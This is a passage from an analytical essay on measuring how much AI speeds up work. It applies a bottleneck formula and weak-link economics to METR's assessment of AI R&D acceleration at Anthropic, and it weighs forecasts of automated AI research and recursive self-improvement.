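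Economists who think *σ* is below 1 compare tasks to links in a chain, which is only as strong as its weakest link. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), using a model in which growth can depend on essential tasks that are hard to improve, even if AI takes over most tasks. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti fitted a similar model to American data in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). In their projection, automation speeds up growth so slowly that output in 2040 is only about 4% higher than it would have been otherwise.

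By the same reasoning, the last tasks are the most valuable ones to automate. Suppose a job has ten equal steps and AI removes the human labour from one step after another. The job becomes 1.11 times as fast after the first step is automated, twice as fast after five, five times as fast after eight, and ten times as fast after nine. Each removal saves the same number of hours, but output per hour rises slowly at first and then sharply. Anyone tracking only total output would get little warning of the sharp rise, which is one reason to track the steps separately.

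As AI speeds up some tasks, people also spend a growing share of their time on the work it can't do. If AI makes 55% of the work in a 100-hour project 12 times faster, the project takes 49.6 hours. The work AI didn't speed up still takes 45 hours, but its share of the total time rises from 45% to 91%.

Weak links don't have to stay weak, because a company can aim its AI at the slowest step or drop that step altogether. The software company that He and colleagues studied did some of both when its reviewers couldn't keep up. A forecast that treats *s* as fixed would miss this kind of change.

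### When the list of tasks changes

Both rules start from a list of tasks as people did them before AI. But new technology also creates tasks. In Wright's factories, new operations took about a sixth of the working time.

The bottleneck formula can include this by adding a term *n*, the hours of new work as a share of the original hours:

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k* + *n*)

If supervising AI takes 5% of the original hours, a 12-fold speed-up on 55% of the work makes the work as a whole 1.8 times as fast instead of 2.0. An investigator who used last year's list of tasks would miss that 5%, because supervising AI wasn't on the list.

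Over longer periods, a fixed list of tasks becomes nearly useless. *New Frontiers* (2022), by the economist David Autor and colleagues, traced job titles through decades of US census records and found that about 60% of workers in 2018 did kinds of work that had not existed in 1940. Someone who listed the tasks of 1940 and measured the hours in each every year would have had accurate figures, but for a shrinking part of the economy. Updating the list raises the index-weight problem described earlier for software.

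### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Researchers can rarely see both how much AI speeds up individual workers and how fast the workers' organisation advances. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides some evidence on both. From 12 August to 29 October, a small METR team examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, pull requests and spending on AI agents.

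In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model said on average that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months before for an earlier model, Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The Decoder reported that in March 2026 the median answer among 130 employees had been 4 times, which Anthropic considered a little high.

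These numbers are hard to interpret. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers one strict reading of the March figure, which is that the company would be just as happy if its technical staff had no AI but could do four hours of work in every hour. People answering a quick poll may have meant something much looser, such as how fast they get through the tasks they give to AI. In a wider METR survey published in May 2026, respondents reported working 3 times as fast but said their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the Slack polls as very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into their answers.

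Anthropic as a whole had sped up much less. Since October 2025, its models' scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). From all its evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

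The bottleneck formula shows how AI could speed up some work 12-fold but all of the work only 2-fold. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and didn't change the rest, the whole would go 2.02 times as fast. This is only an illustration, because the 55% was chosen to make the numbers fit, not measured. If we instead averaged the logarithms of the speedups, weighted by share of work, a 12-fold gain on 28% of the work would have about the same effect.

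Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, went in the other direction. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, asked how much faster researchers must be working for progress to double:

1. Models improve because companies use more computing power to train them and because researchers find better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, the methods must improve more than twice as fast to double the total, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Cotra widened this to 2 to 3 because the doubling itself is uncertain.
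2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumed that the two matter equally and can partly replace each other, so that progress rises with the square root of labour. Labour must then have sped up by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour every month. That brings the figure to around 10.

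Cotra noted that this is close to the 12 that staff reported. But the agreement depends heavily on the second step. If experiments take half the time needed to find an improvement and run no faster than before, the bottleneck formula caps the gain at 2, however quickly the researchers think. In that case, faster labour alone could not make methods improve 2.5 times as fast. AI might also be making the experiments more productive, for example by finding faults before an expensive run begins. Anthropic removed METR's analysis of such bottlenecks from the public version.

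### How solid the doubling is

The figure of 1.9 compares two growth rates, so an error in either could make it wrong. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's early progress may have been unusually slow, which would make any later progress look fast by comparison. It also listed reasons it might be underestimating the change, including signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months.

The result also depends on which models and methods the analyst chooses. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and that adding other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Anthropic may partly have been catching up with rivals that had already made the same improvements.

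The philosopher Toby Ord also arrived at 1.4, but by a different method, according to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that publishes research on AI risk. He argued that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and that such runs bring a one-off jump. For example, if the index had been rising by 10 points a year and then rose by 19, and 5 of those points came from the jump, the underlying pace would be 14 points a year, or 1.4 times the old one. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but this doesn't fully answer Ord's objection, because computing power can grow steadily over several years while the amount used to train models rises in a few large steps.

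METR's defenders reply that the scores were never its main evidence, only what Anthropic allowed it to publish. The company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from a report of about 100 pages. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That may be a good reason, but it leaves outsiders relying on METR's judgement. METR admits that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its staff disagreed about it.

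This uncertainty matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress that is plausibly due to AI. In August, the company reported a speed-up of less than 2. METR got 1.97 using Anthropic's private figures, according to 80,000 Hours. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. An index with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 can't settle whether progress is just under or just over twice the old rate. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has crossed the threshold.

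### Better tools or more spending

Even if the pace of progress has doubled, AI may not be the only cause. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress would be 1.2 times as fast without AI. AI would then be multiplying the pace by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. In the bottleneck formula, a 12-fold speed-up would need to cover only 44% of the work to have that effect.

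Naam reports a rival explanation from the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. They leave open how much of it came from AI. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* describes a similar objection from sceptics of METR's study, who think that spending on computing drives Anthropic's progress and is growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

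Progress could speed up without any help from AI. Suppose a company's research inputs tripled every year until 2025 and have grown ninefold a year since. In many models of economic growth, the rate of progress depends on the percentage growth of the inputs. Ninefold growth is two triplings, so progress would be twice as fast even if every researcher worked as before.

METR's finding on training compute rules out only one version of this, because companies also pay for experiments, staff and data. METR had access to Anthropic's headcount and other inputs, and according to 80,000 Hours it concluded that a hiring spree or a new source of data might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted. The public report omits most of the reasoning behind this conclusion, so readers can't compare that reasoning with Imas and Garicano's.

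Part of the disagreement may also be about labels. When a researcher spends several thousand dollars a day on coding agents, an accountant can record it as more spending on computing, while METR would count the results as a contribution from AI, and both would be correct. Anthropic could reduce this ambiguity by publishing its spending on agents separately from its spending on experiments and training, with the growth rate of each.

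### Turning horizons into dates

Forecasters who want a date for transformative AI have to combine task measures with assumptions about feedback. The best-known attempt comes from the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*. Its forecasters start with METR's time horizon, choose a horizon at which AI could do all of a company's coding, and extend the trend to that point.

The forecast date depends heavily on the horizon length that forecasters choose. Suppose full automation of coding requires a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. Getting there from 40 hours takes 5.6 doublings, which at 3.6 months each would take 20 months, until the summer of 2028. If the required horizon is ten working years, the date is a year later. If the forecaster instead starts from the 16 minutes that Naam estimated for real research tasks at OpenAI, reaching 2,000 hours takes almost 13 doublings,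 and the date becomes late 2030.

The shape of the trend matters too. *AI 2027* gave substantial weight to a version in which each doubling takes about 10% less time than the one before, which cuts the 20 months to 16. In this version, if the first doubling takes 3.6 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 36 months, at which point the horizon becomes infinite. The rationale is that an agent able to handle month-long projects may need few new skills to handle year-long ones, but the data so far can't distinguish such a curve from an ordinary exponential.

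The next step is to estimate how much automated coding speeds up research. Programming is only part of that research, so the group's later model also includes computing power for experiments and what it calls research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Extra coding labour helps less as experiments become the bottleneck. Better AI then speeds up the research that produces the next AI, and the model repeats the calculation. 80,000 Hours notes that the original scenario had AI research running at double speed in early 2027, so METR's finding would put Anthropic a few months ahead of that timeline.

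A forecaster can easily count this feedback twice. AI was already helping to build new models when METR measured the doubling time of 3.6 months, so dividing that figure by 1.9 would count the same help again. Only help beyond the current level should shorten the doubling time further.

The feedback leads to runaway growth only if each improvement contributes enough to the next. Suppose a 10% improvement in AI makes research productive enough to yield a further improvement of *r* times 10%, then *r*² times 10%, and so on. If *r* is below 1, the improvements shrink toward zero and total 10% × 1/(1 − *r*). If *r* is 1 or more, they sustain themselves. In September 2026, Naam estimated in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In this simple version, *r* would then be between 0.1 and 0.2, so feedback would add only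 11% to 25% to each improvement.

METR's study, published two months later, suggests a stronger loop but doesn't measure *r*. METR found no evidence that limits on computing power, data or research methods would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but its view of these limits changed several times during the study and it isn't confident in the conclusion. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

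Others extrapolate from data on automation itself. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, who extended Anthropic's automation data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Weak links are a reason for caution, because the share of tasks that Claude leads could rise quickly through the easier work and then stall, and the remaining tasks would determine how fast the research goes.

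### Why aggregates are still worth keeping

The staff polls at Anthropic could be read as showing that research there was going 12 times as fast, but by the capability index it was going only 1.9 times as fast. An aggregate measure like the index doesn't identify which tasks AI has sped up, but it does include the effects of waiting, failed experiments, reviews, meetings and any bottlenecks nobody thought to list. Measures taken further downstream reflect more of these bottlenecks. Demirer and colleagues found the same pattern in software, where agents increased the number of changed lines far more than the number of releases.

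National productivity statistics can help decide between estimates built from tasks. US labour productivity has recently grown by about 2.2% a year. If AI added the 1.8 percentage points a year that Anthropic estimates, output per hour would rise by about 22% in five years instead of 11%, which would be easy to see. The gain Acemoglu estimates, less than 0.1 points a year, would be too small to detect. Several years of ordinary growth after AI had spread through most workplaces would therefore be strong evidence against Anthropic's estimate, however much time AI saved on individual tasks. Before then, slow growth could mean only that few firms have reorganised their work.

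Aggregate indexes track overall progress but don't show what caused it. Anthropic's index, for example, would rise faster if the company doubled its spending on experiments. The index is also made up of tasks with checkable answers, so it misses bottlenecks in work that benchmarks leave out and may overstate progress. It may also understate progress. 80,000 Hours notes that AI's mathematics scores have not started rising much faster, even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

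An aggregate becomes more informative next to a task measure. Rearranging the bottleneck formula gives the share of the work that AI must have sped up:

*s* = (1 − 1/*G*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

where *G* is the overall speed-up. With *G* at 1.9 and *k* at 12, *s* is 52%. If staff have exaggerated and the true *k* is 6, *s* is 57%, and if *k* is 30 it is 49%. The answer hardly depends on the weakest piece of evidence, the staff's opinion of their own productivity. It is much more sensitive to the aggregate. With *k* still at 12, an overall speed-up of 1.4 would put *s* at 31%, and one of 3 would put it at 73%. These shares assume that AI caused the entire speed-up and that every part of the research is needed in fixed proportions. If an investigator repeated the calculation each year with the same assumptions, a rising *s* would suggest that AI was reaching work it had not helped with before, whereas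 a rising *k* with a flat *s* would suggest that it was only getting faster at the same tasks.
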